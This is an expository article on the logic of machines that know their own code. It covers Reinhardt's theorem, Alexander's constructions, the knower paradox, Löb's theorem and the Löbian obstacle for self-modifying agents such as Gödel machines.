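4. If φ were false, the machine would know φ by step 2, and φ would then be true by step 3. So φ is true.
5. If the machine knows the premises in steps 1 to 3, it can make the same deduction, so it knows φ. In symbols, Kφ.
6. By step 2, Kφ implies that φ is false. But step 4 showed that φ is true, which is a contradiction.

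Only step 5 uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity. The machine knows the premise in step 1 because it knows arithmetic, and the one in step 2 because it knows its code. It knows Kφ → φ only if it knows that it is factive, at least for this φ. Without that knowledge, the proof stops at step 4, and φ is a truth that the machine does not know.

Suppose someone nevertheless builds a machine that accepts both its correct code and its own factivity. It deduces φ and puts it on its list. It can then simulate program e until φ appears, and conclude that φ is false. It now accepts a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it will list every sentence, including 0 = 1. Its belief that it was never wrong is therefore false.

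Reinhardt's result is sometimes stated as "a knowing machine cannot know its own code". Alexander points out that this omits an assumption in Reinhardt's axioms, that the machine knows its own factivity (that whatever it knows is true). Dropping either this assumption or the assumption that the machine knows its own code avoids the contradiction.

### A machine that knows it is truthful

One way is to let the machine know its own factivity but not its code. In the same paper, Alexander simplifies an earlier construction by Timothy Carlson and Stewart Shapiro to obtain such a machine. Let Σ be a set of sentences containing the axioms of Peano arithmetic and the axioms of a knowing machine, including Kφ → φ for every φ. The machine knows φ exactly if φ is true and also follows from Σ. (Whether Kφ is true depends on whether the shorter sentence φ is true, so one can settle the shorter sentences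 first and work outwards.)

Each sentence of the form Kφ → φ is true, because the definition allows the machine to know only truths. Each is also in Σ, so it follows from Σ and the machine knows it. Alexander checks that the other sentences in Σ are true as well, so everything that follows from Σ is true. The truth requirement therefore excludes none of the consequences of Σ, and the machine knows exactly those consequences, which a program can list.

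This machine knows that it does not know 0 = 1. This is consistent with Gödel's second theorem, which concerns an arithmetical sentence about a particular formal system or program. The machine does not know which program lists its knowledge, so it cannot translate "I do not know 0 = 1" into that arithmetical sentence.

Carlson proved a stronger result in 2000, confirming a conjecture of Reinhardt's. A machine can know that it is factive and also know that *some* program lists its knowledge:

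K∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e).

Here φ may contain a free variable x. The formula means that the machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ.

Adding "some program lists what I know" to Σ makes the earlier argument circular. To show that the truth requirement excludes nothing, one must first show that all of Σ is true. But the new sentence is obviously true only if the truth requirement excludes nothing, since otherwise a program might be unable to leave out the false sentences. Carlson's proof relied on deep theorems about ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past infinity.

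### A machine that knows its exact code

The other way is to let the machine know its own code but not know that it is factive. Alexander constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code*.

1. For every number n, form a set of sentences Σ(n). It contains the axioms of arithmetic, basic logical truths and all the axioms of knowledge except factivity. It also contains the sentence ∀x(Kφ ↔ ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n) for every formula φ with at most one gap, x. This means that the machine knows φ of a number x exactly if program n lists the pair made up of x and the number of φ. Finally, whenever a sentence ψ is in Σ(n), so is Kψ.
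2. Some program lists every pair ⟨m, ⌜φ⌝⟩ for which φ, with m put into its gap, follows from Σ(n). Call its number f(n). A program can calculate f(n) from n, because changing n only changes which number appears in the axioms.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n and program f(n) list the same set. Fix this n.
4. Let the machine know exactly the sentences that follow from Σ(n).

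For most values of n, Σ(n) contains false sentences. For instance, if program n lists the prime numbers, it does not list the consequences of Σ(n). By the recursion theorem, there is a value of n for which program n does list those consequences, so the claim about program n in Σ(n) is true.

Alexander then checks that every sentence in Σ(n) is true of this machine. Anything that follows from true sentences is true, so the machine is factive. It also knows its code, since Σ(n) contains both the sentences about program n and the same sentences with K in front.

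The machine can use its code to answer more specific questions about itself. For example, it can work out the number of a program that lists exactly the Turing machines it knows will run forever.

Although the machine does not know its own factivity, it knows some instances of it. It knows that 1 + 1 = 2, so it also knows that if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, however, it knows Kφ → φ only for sentences φ that it already knows. It therefore cannot rule out that it will one day list 0 = 1, although it never will. This is close to the position Gödel described, in which a mind can see that its theorems are true one at a time but cannot guarantee that they are all true.

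### A claimed exception

Aldini and colleagues argue that a machine that knows its code can also know its factivity in one special case. Let φ(x) be the formula "program x outputs 1 when given its own number as input". A machine that knows its code can find a number e for which it knows that it knows φ(x) exactly if x is in W_e. Putting e in place of x gives their first formula:

K(Kφ(e) ↔ e ∈ W_e).

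Their second formula is an instance of known factivity:

K(Kφ(e) → φ(e)).

The second formula follows from the first only if the machine also knows that e ∈ W_e implies φ(e), meaning that program e outputs 1 on input e whenever e is in W_e. Aldini and colleagues do not state a convention that would guarantee this. Under a common convention, W_e is the set of inputs on which program e stops, whatever it outputs, so the first formula can be true while the second is false.

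To see this, suppose that program e, given an input x, searches the list of Alexander's machine for φ(x), and outputs 0 and stops if it finds it. Program e then stops on exactly those numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x), so the first formula is true.

The machine can determine from the text of program e that the program never outputs 1, so it knows that φ(e) is false. If it also knew Kφ(e) → φ(e), it could conclude that it would never list φ(e). An inconsistent machine would list every sentence, including φ(e), so in reaching this conclusion the machine would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules that out for a consistent machine that knows its code. The second formula is therefore false.

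Aldini and colleagues could instead stipulate that x is in W_e exactly when program e outputs 1 on x. Then e ∈ W_e means the same as φ(e), and the second formula follows immediately. But by Löb's theorem, Alexander's machine must then already know φ(e), so it learns nothing new from being told that φ(e) is true if it knows φ(e).

They sum up the result by saying that if I know which universal machine I am, I know that my knowledge is factive, and they make a similar claim in *Theory of Knowing Machines*. Even with the helpful convention, they have shown this for only one sentence. The machine still cannot know Kφ → φ for the sentence in Reinhardt's proof, so their special case does not affect his theorem.

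### The knower paradox

Reinhardt's proof treats K as an operator placed in front of a sentence, rather than as a property of the sentence's number. The diagonal lemma therefore cannot directly produce a sentence that is true exactly when the machine does not know it. The proof can still construct such a sentence by using the machine's code, because "program e lists x" is a formula about numbers that picks out the sentences the machine knows.

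In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a paradox that involves no code, because it treats knowledge as a property of sentences from the start. They arrived at it by studying a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise exam. For a simple version, suppose a text file in the invoice program's directory contains only this sentence:

*The invoice program does not know the sentence in this file.*

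If the program knew the sentence "The program does not know this sentence," the sentence would be true, and so the program would not know it. This contradiction shows that the program does not know the sentence, so the sentence is true. But if the program can follow this reasoning and knows that whatever it knows is true, it learns that the sentence is true and therefore knows it after all.

*Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017) identifies three principles behind the contradiction. Whatever is known is true, an agent can know this about knowledge, and an agent can come to know what it deduces from something it knows. Hardly anyone gives up the first, so philosophers have argued over which of the other two to abandon. Jerzak keeps all three and gives up part of classical logic.

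In his system, a sentence can have the value 0, ½ or 1, and the negation of a sentence with the value v has the value 1 − v. The sentence in the file has the value ½, and so does its negation. Deriving a contradiction from a sentence no longer proves its negation, because the sentence may have the value ½ rather than 0. This blocks the step from "if the program knows the sentence, it does not know it" to "the program does not know it".

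This approach has considerable drawbacks. Jerzak has to restrict proof by contradiction, one of the most common methods in mathematics, for sentences about truth and knowledge. The ordinary "if" also stops working properly. "If φ then φ", read as "not φ, or φ", has the value ½ whenever φ does, so it is no longer a logical truth. Jerzak borrows a more complicated "if" from the philosopher Hartry Field to repair this.

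He thinks the trade-off is worthwhile for everyday sentences like the one in the file, since a reader can see what the sentence refers to and follow every step. He is less sure about mathematical knowledge. A formal statement that knowledge is factive refers to sentences by number, so someone who knows that knowledge is factive may not know which sentence the number 587 stands for. The idealised agents in his models are also not machines, because they know every mathematical truth and no program can list all of those.

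Jerzak's logic would not allow a machine to know both its code and its factivity either. The sentence φ in Reinhardt's proof is about which numbers a program lists, so it is purely arithmetical, and Jerzak keeps classical logic for such sentences. In his models, the claim that the agent knows an arithmetical sentence is also either true or false. So no sentence in the proof has the value ½, and the contradiction follows as before.

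Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, keeps classical logic but limits how an agent can use its own factivity. He distinguishes axioms that the agent trusts completely from true axioms that the agent may not know or may know only with low conviction. An argument that uses the second kind cannot add to the agent's knowledge. He proves that if factivity is an axiom of the second kind, the remaining principles are consistent with arithmetic even when knowledge is a property of sentences.

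Alexander trusts the mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem, but he does not count himself as knowing it because he has not found a proof. An agent could similarly accept that it is never wrong without using this as a premise when it works out what it knows. Giving up that premise is a smaller sacrifice than giving up proof by contradiction, and it explains why the invoice program cannot use its supposed factivity to learn the sentence in the file.

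### What it would mean for an AI to know a theorem

These results would say little about real AI systems if nobody could explain what it means for such a system to know something. Alexander reports that researchers on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities like those of people, often raise this question. His answer is again to ask for a list. According to Alexander, in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, an AI knows a sentence of arithmetic with K added exactly if it would eventually include that sentence in its response to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." ("EA" stands for epistemic arithmetic, the name of this language.)

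The word "know" appears in both the definition and the command, so the definition looks circular. Alexander replies that the AI responds according to its own understanding of the word, which does not depend on how anyone else defines it. He compares this to defining "the 0⁰ of a calculator" as whatever the calculator displays when someone enters 0⁰. Some calculators display 1 and others an error message, but the definition works for all of them.

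Alexander shows that simply asking the AI whether it knows each sentence, and counting those to which it answers yes, gives the wrong result for an ideal reasoner. Suppose the AI never wrongly answers yes, knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic and draws every simple inference from what it knows. It would then answer yes to every theorem of arithmetic. If a Turing machine stops, arithmetic can prove that it stops, so one could solve the halting problem by asking the AI, "Do you know that this machine stops?" No program can solve the halting problem, so an AI that never wrongly answers yes must miss an axiom or fail to draw a simple inference. A list avoids this problem because the AI never has to answer no for a sentence that has not yet appeared on it.

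On this definition, an AI's "knowledge" may include falsehoods. Alexander treats factivity as a property of just those AIs whose lists contain only truths. By Reinhardt's theorem, a list that obeys the axioms of knowledge cannot include both every sentence of the form Kφ → φ and the sentences that identify the AI's code.

Impossibility results carry over to AI in this way, but possibility results may not. Alexander's machine only lists the consequences of its axioms, and it could not understand the command in his definition. He regards possibility results as only some evidence that an AI could do the same.

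The definition also requires an AI that is deterministic, always obeys, never makes mistakes from tiredness and receives no new information while it is listing. A system that had learned to withhold some of its results would count as not knowing them. Alexander also notes that an AI could use the definition for another AI it had built but not for itself, because its own response would depend on what it took "know" to mean, which would make the definition circular again.

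### What an agent can learn about its origin

Reinhardt's theorem does not prevent an agent from learning who made it, when, how or for what purpose. The agent may learn exactly how it was built, provided it does not also know that it is never wrong.

The proviso is necessary because a complete record of how an agent was made may reveal its code. The record might include the source code, or the training data, settings and random seed from which an ideal reasoner could calculate the final weights. An agent that knows it is never wrong can consistently learn that a particular firm built it in March to check invoices, because many programs fit that description, but it cannot also learn from the record exactly which program produces all its knowledge.

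Reading the record also changes what the agent knows, so a record that gives only the agent's earlier program may no longer identify the program that lists its knowledge afterwards. To identify its own code, the agent has to take into account what it has just read. Alexander's machine shows that this is possible in principle.

The theorem does not apply to most real agents because they make mistakes. An invoice program with a wrong tax rate is not factive, so step 3 of the proof does not hold for it. It can read its source code without losing knowledge of its own infallibility, because it never had that knowledge.

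An agent that is in fact never wrong can also avoid the contradiction by being uncertain. Suppose it is 99% sure that program e lists everything it is certain of, and 99% sure that everything on that list is true. The probability that both are true is at least 98%, so the agent should be at least 98% confident in the sentence φ from Reinhardt's proof. But the agent lists only sentences it is certain of, so it does not list φ. Therefore, if program e really does produce the agent's list, φ is true and the agent's confidence in it is justified.

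Here the proof fails at step 5, which requires the agent to know φ, not just find it very likely. High confidence also does not obey the axioms of knowledge. An agent that knows each of a hundred claims also knows that they are all true, but an agent that is 99% confident in each of a hundred independent claims should be only about 37% confident that all are true. An agent could therefore read its entire source code, check ten thousand of its past conclusions and become very confident that it makes no mistakes. This confidence is the "empirical certainty" Gödel thought we could have about ourselves.

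## What a maker can know about its machine that the machine cannot

By Reinhardt's theorem, a machine cannot know both its exact code and that everything it knows is true, but someone else can know both. Suppose an engineer builds a machine and knows that program e lists everything the machine knows and that everything on the list is true. The sentence φ from Reinhardt's proof is true exactly if program e never lists it. If φ were on the list, it would be false, but the list contains no falsehoods. The engineer can therefore conclude that φ is not on the list and so is true.

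The engineer has proved a truth that the machine will never list. If the machine reached the same conclusion, it would have to list φ, which would make φ false. The engineer can list φ without making it false. A customer who knew the same two facts could also prove φ, so the prover doesn't need to have built the machine. If the engineer is also a truthful machine, there is a similar sentence about the engineer's own program that the engineer will never list.

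### Machines that know about one another

In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) works out how much of this knowledge a family of truthful machines can have about one another. He numbers the machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, and places some below others in an order that a program can list. The order must have no infinite descent, meaning that anyone who keeps moving to a lower machine eventually has to stop. In the usual order of the numbers, for example, one can move down from machine 5 at most five times, although one can move up forever.

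Alexander proves that two arrangements are possible:

| What each machine knows | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | Every machine's, including its own | Only those of machines below it |
| Truthfulness | Only that of machines below it | Its own and that of machines below it |
| That a machine has some code | True of every machine | True of every machine |

In both arrangements, a machine knows the code and the truthfulness of every machine below it, just as the engineer does. Knowing their truthfulness means that, for each sentence φ, it knows that if a given lower machine knows φ, then φ is true. It need not know a single general statement covering every φ.

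The proof for the first arrangement extends the construction of a machine that knows its own code. One program lists what every machine knows, and the recursion theorem makes the machines' axioms about that program true. Alexander then checks the axioms about truthfulness from the bottom up. In the numerical order, machine 0 has no such axioms, so everything it knows is true. Machine 1 has axioms stating that machine 0 is truthful, which the previous step showed to be correct. The same argument works for machine 2 and each machine after it.

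This method fails for the second arrangement, because each machine has axioms about its own truthfulness, and checking them would require having already checked them. Alexander instead extends Carlson's method. He labels each statement about a machine's own knowledge, so that the statement covers only what follows from axioms with smaller labels. He can then check the axioms in increasing order of their labels and erase the labels at the end.

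Two machines cannot both know each other's code and truthfulness. If they did, the first could work out from the second's code that the second lists "if the first machine knows φ, then φ is true". The first knows that whatever the second lists is true, so it would learn that it is itself truthful. It would learn its own code in the same way, but Reinhardt's theorem shows that no machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

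Suppose machine 0 knows the code and truthfulness of machine 1, machine 1 knows those of machine 2, and so on without end. No machine in this chain learns about itself from another, so the previous argument does not apply. Alexander (2011) reported in the talk abstract *Well-foundedness of machine knowers* that such a chain is impossible if the machines can comprehend recursive (or computable) ordinals, which are numbers that continue counting past infinity and that a program can describe.

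*Self-referential theories* shows how much depends on that condition. If the machines' language has a symbol for computable ordinals and the machines know rudimentary facts about these ordinals, both arrangements fail for every order with infinite descent. Without the symbol, both arrangements work for some of these orders. Alexander proves this without producing an example. If no such order worked, one could use arithmetic and a definition of arithmetical truth to pick out exactly the orders without infinite descent, but those resources are provably too weak.

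### Ordinals as programs that print programs

The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. After all of these comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, names ordinals with programs that print other programs:

- `End` stops without printing anything, and stands for 0.
- `Print('End')` prints the program for 0, and stands for 1.
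- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the program for 1, and stands for 2.
- A program that prints all the programs in this series, one after another forever, stands for ω.
- A program that prints only the program for ω stands for ω + 1.

A program stands for an ordinal only if everything it prints does too. Its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that prints its own text therefore cannot stand for an ordinal, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

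No sequence of ordinals can go down forever. From ω + 1 one can step down to ω, but the next step must land on a whole number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

### Why the child ranks below its parent

Alexander measures a truthful machine by its level, the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can name. A machine can name an ordinal if it has a program for that ordinal and knows that the program stands for an ordinal, even if it does not know which one. A machine that could name only 0, 1, 2 and so on would have level ω.

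Suppose a truthful parent machine builds a truthful child, and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful.

1. The parent writes a program P that prints every program the child would list as standing for an ordinal. It can do this by pasting the child's code into a simulator, which it never has to run.
2. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints stands for an ordinal.
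3. It follows that P stands for an ordinal too, and the parent knows this.
4. P's ordinal is greater than every ordinal the child can name.

The parent can therefore name a larger ordinal than the child can. If the child's level is ω, P stands for ω and the parent's level is at least ω + 1.

As *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* points out, the parent need not know that it is itself truthful. All it needs to know about ordinals is that a program represents an ordinal if all of the program's outputs do. The result also rules out an endless descending chain of such machines, because their levels are ordinals, which cannot decrease forever.

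Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, the law that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. His version for machines rules out an endless line of truthful machines in which each is the sole creator of the next and knows the next one's code and truthfulness. In the earlier paper he took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. But the theorem doesn't limit how long a finite line can be. If the first machine has an infinite level, a billion generations could follow it.

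### Whether the measure captures intelligence

Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise. Someone who has found programs for ω, ω·2 and ω·3 can continue the pattern indefinitely, but needs a new idea to reach ω·ω. No machine can name every computable ordinal, because a program that printed all the programs that name ordinals would itself name one, and that ordinal would have to be greater than itself. He accepts that an AI could be good at solving problems and bad at naming ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. A child could also be much faster than its parent and more useful in practice.

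The parent in the proof, however, needs no creativity. Suppose an idealised clerk knows arithmetic and the basic rule about ordinals, is given the source code of a brilliant mathematical machine, and somehow knows that the machine is truthful. The clerk outranks the machine by pasting its code into P. The clerk can also learn every theorem the machine knows by working out that the machine lists it and inferring that it is true.

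The theorem therefore compares the child with a parent that has access to everything the child knows, so the theorem is a poor guide to whether one machine can design a cleverer one. Most of the difficulty comes from the assumption that the parent knows the child is truthful.

### Parents who know less

An engineer can write a program without knowing all its properties. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and the engineer may not know whether it will ever find one. Programs are therefore an exception to Gödel's remark in his 1951 lecture that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Gödel's reason was that creatures have only the properties their creator gave them.

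The proof fails at step 2 if the parent does not know that its child is truthful, and a parent can then build a truthful child that outranks it. For example, a parent that knows only elementary arithmetic could build a child that lists the consequences of a powerful set theory, without knowing whether the theory is true. If the theory is true, the child is truthful and can name much larger ordinals than its parent can.

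A machine that knows its own code can also print a copy of itself, and the copy will have the same level. The machine cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. An endless line of copies is therefore consistent with the theorem.

Two parents can avoid the limit in another way. Each writes part of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that the child is truthful, but neither has all the code needed to write P, so the child may outrank them both. This depends on the secrecy, not just on having two parents, because if they shared their code, each would outrank the child. If a single grandparent built both parents and could infer the child's code and truthfulness from those of the parents, the child would still rank below the grandparent.

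Choosing the child's design at random from a finite list doesn't help a lone parent. To know that the child is truthful, the parent must know that every design on the list is truthful, and a parent that knows this outranks them all.

A child might also overtake its parent by learning from the world after being built. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* argues that the child will have made only finitely many observations at any time, so one could report them to the parent before comparing the two. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent, and the child may still have overtaken the parent as it was at the time of building.

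### The mathematics of a simulated civilisation

*Mathematical Shortcomings in a Simulated Universe* (Alexander, 2018) applies similar reasoning to a civilisation. Suppose we program a simulation of people who do mathematics. A monolith with a keyboard descends among them, with instructions to keep recording the strongest mathematical axioms they can think of and never to record a falsehood. Because the simulation is deterministic and we know its source code, we can write a program that generates L, the list of every axiom they will ever record, without having to run that program.

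If we can trust L, we know that every statement in L is true, and this truth goes beyond all their axioms. So either we cannot trust their recorded mathematics, or it is weaker than ours. Alexander finds this paradoxical because we could give the inhabitants huge brains and vast reserves of energy, and could even add fake monoliths that punish people for asserting certain falsehoods.

The argument has two problems. We may be unable to state "every statement in L is true" in the language of set theory, which the inhabitants use, and L might already contain an equivalent sentence that refers to itself. Alexander avoids both problems by using ordinals. From the source code, we can write a program for an ordinal larger than any that the inhabitants' axioms let them name, and if we trust those axioms, we know that the program stands for an ordinal.

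He suspects the same dilemma applies to us. If we chose one new axiom every thousand years and never revised it, he thinks our safeguards against error would have to fail unless they made the axioms too weak. This doesn't follow, because the simulated people might record only truths, including some beyond our mathematics, even if we couldn't know that they had. Our own safeguards could also work for a million years without anyone being able to know that they would never fail.

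### When the maker tells the machine

Suppose the engineer is never wrong and tries to tell the machine what it cannot work out for itself by writing, "Program e lists everything you know, and everything you know is true." Both claims are true when the engineer writes them.

If the message describes the machine as it was before reading the message, the machine can accept both halves. It can then prove φ, as the engineer did, and add it to its list. This isn't contradictory because program e still never lists φ. The machine now knows more than program e lists, so it knows the code and truthfulness of its earlier self but not its present code. The engineer can send the new code, but if the machine learns something from that message, the new code will be out of date too.

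The engineer could try to allow for the message's effect on what the machine knows. By the recursion theorem, there is a program n that lists exactly what the machine will know after it accepts the sentence "program n lists everything you know, including this". If the machine began with the axioms of Alexander's code-knowing machine, except those about its code, it can accept this sentence and remain truthful.

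The machine cannot then add the belief "everything you know is true", if this covers what it knows after adding it. Suppose the engineer finds a program m that takes both halves of the message into account, and sends them together. The machine can now carry out Reinhardt's proof about program m, and the contradiction leads it to list every sentence. The first half of the message is true, because program m also lists every sentence. The second half, that everything the machine knows is true, was correct before the machine accepted it but is now false.

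The engineer could send the assurance first. Carlson's result shows that a machine can know that it is truthful and that some program lists its knowledge, but it cannot then add that program's number to what it knows. The machine can accept either half of the message about its present self, but not both.

A machine that knows its exact code cannot infer that it is truthful from what it knows about its engineer. It cannot know both that the engineer is never wrong and that the engineer knows it to be truthful, because its own truthfulness would follow. Testimony ordinarily fails to give knowledge because the speaker is unreliable or the hearer is too gullible. Here it fails even though the engineer knows the truth and reports it honestly, and the machine may have excellent reasons to trust the engineer. The machine can treat the engineer's message as strong evidence that it is truthful, but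 it cannot know this without giving up its knowledge of its code.

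## Whether an agent can prove that its own reasoning is sound

A machine could try to prove that its reasoning is correct instead of taking the engineer's word for it. A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Suppose the invoice program draws all its conclusions from a system T that contains elementary arithmetic, and knows that it does. The arithmetical sentence □φ states that T proves φ. To establish that T is sound, the program would have to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

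### Löb's theorem

*Löb's theorem* states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can carry out the calculation that checks the proof.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Roughly, ψ is true exactly if a proof of ψ would guarantee φ.
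2. T therefore proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), and by (a) it proves □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. Applying (b) twice, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. By (c), □ψ implies □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
5. The assumption gives φ from □φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
6. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
7. By (a), T proves □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

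The same argument works if □ means "the agent believes" rather than "the agent can formally prove", provided that beliefs obey (a), (b) and (c) and the agent's language contains sentences about its own beliefs like ψ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason. For example, the logic S4 has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, so with such sentences it would prove every sentence in its language. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

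### An agent that acts only on proofs

An agent can usually get on with its work without proving that it is sound. The difficulty becomes practical if the agent may act only on what it has proved. Suppose the firm lets the invoice program pay invoice i only after proving C(i), the statement that paying it is correct. An engineer offers a new version that uses the same axioms and the same rule but finds proofs faster. Installing it is also an action, so the old version must first prove that every payment the new version makes will be correct. It might reason as follows:

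1. The new version pays invoice i only if it has proved C(i) from T.
2. So if the new version pays invoice i, then □C(i).
3. If □C(i), then C(i).
4. So every payment the new version makes is correct.

The old version can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the new version's code. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove step 3 for a given invoice only if it can prove that paying that invoice is correct. If it could prove step 3 for all invoices, it could prove that paying any invoice is correct, including a forged one. So it cannot use this argument to approve a version that is exactly as careful as itself.

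Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, uses the term "tiling" for agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The old version can still approve a replacement that uses only a few fixed tests, because it can prove facts about such a program directly from the code. The obstacle arises when the new version's decisions will depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) argues that a realistic theory has to cover such cases, because an agent often cannot predict what a successor will do. *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) presents the problem as a question about how an agent can reason about future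 versions of itself.

The same obstacle arises when an agent only delegates the search for proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to do this using the machine's own axioms. When the assistant reports that it has proved C(i), the machine learns □C(i) but cannot infer C(i). It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

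A simple repair is to let a proof of □C(i) also permit the payment. The machine can then act on the assistant's report without proving that T is sound, because the engineer who wrote the rule has taken responsibility for that assumption. But Weaver shows that the repair is incomplete, because the machine might prove "C(i), or T proves C(i)" without being able to prove either half. The payment should be safe whichever half is true, but the new rule doesn't permit it.

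A more basic objection is that few AI systems work by proving things. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent success had come from statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world depends on uncertain assumptions about that world. A program that proves its payments correct therefore can't be certain they are, since it may start from a false supplier record. The objection still leaves open what would justify one version of an agent in trusting the next.

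### Proofs of limited length

A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, but a version of Löb's theorem still applies under that limit. Andrew Critch proved this bounded version in 2016, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that it holds under a weaker assumption about the length of proofs that check other proofs.

That paper applies Löb's theorem to cooperation between two programs. Each program searches for a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of such a program will cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. One can prove from the code that if a proof of cooperation exists within the limit, both copies will cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof then exists, and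 both copies find it.

Here □φ → φ is provable because finding the proof causes the programs to make φ true, whereas proving that an invoice is genuine does not make it genuine. Nobody has yet worked out in general how much longer the resulting proof may need to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by finding the smallest limit at which two particular programs cooperate.

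### Successors with weaker axioms

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a workaround in which each version trusts a system slightly weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and for each k ≥ 0 let T_{k+1} be T_k together with every sentence of the form "if T_k proves φ, then φ".

A version that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. It proves that the successor will pay an invoice only if T₂ proves the payment correct, and T₃'s extra axioms state that whatever T₂ proves is true. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because T₃ has no such axioms about its own proofs.

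The successor can approve a version that uses T₁, and that version can approve one that uses T₀. T₀ has no axioms about the soundness of any system, so a version that uses it cannot approve a successor in this way. If the program began with T₃₆ and replaced itself once a month, it would reach T₀ after three years.

A chain of successors still ends if it starts at an infinite level. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every T_k. A version that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it must choose one, and the levels count down from there, as they did for the parents and children in Alexander's ordering of machines.

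An engineer can restart the countdown by installing a version that uses T₃₆ again. This works well for a firm that expects to keep an engineer, but the approval then comes from the engineer's trust in the axioms of T₃₆, not from the program.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change would be useful. The machine has an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect during the rest of its existence.

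The proof searcher pairs each proposed rewrite with a proof. It runs the rewrite only if the proof establishes that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The rewrite can replace anything, including the searcher. The machine can extend a proof only through a small set of instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it can never add an incorrect step.

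The required proof has to account for the fact that if the machine leaves its code alone, it will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, rather than a small improvement that prevents a larger one. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine may make a provably good change that turns out badly.

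Löb's theorem limits which changes a self-rewriting machine can prove useful. Suppose a rewrite installs a new searcher that will make further changes after finding proofs in the same system. The natural argument for trusting those changes is that the new searcher will first prove them good. But this assumes that the system's proofs are correct, which the system cannot prove in general if it is consistent. The machine can avoid this assumption if the new code does exactly what the old code would have done, but faster, because it can compare the two programs step by step. It might replace a slow multiplication routine this way, but justifying a successor that makes its own decisions would be much harder.

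Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. He argues that this shouldn't worry us, because humans cannot do much about such improvements either. But people regularly adopt software after trying it on a few thousand cases, without any proof that it is better. A machine that requires proof may therefore miss most of the changes its owners would want.

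### Reasoning with probabilities

An agent might avoid the obstacle by being very confident in its reasoning but not certain. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a way for an agent to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

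Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to φ, and let the agent's language contain a symbol for P. Their *reflection principle* requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Under the principle, a program that gives a 70% probability to an invoice being genuine must be certain that this probability is between 69% and 71%, and within any narrower range around 70%. The principle does not require it to be certain that the figure is exactly 70%.

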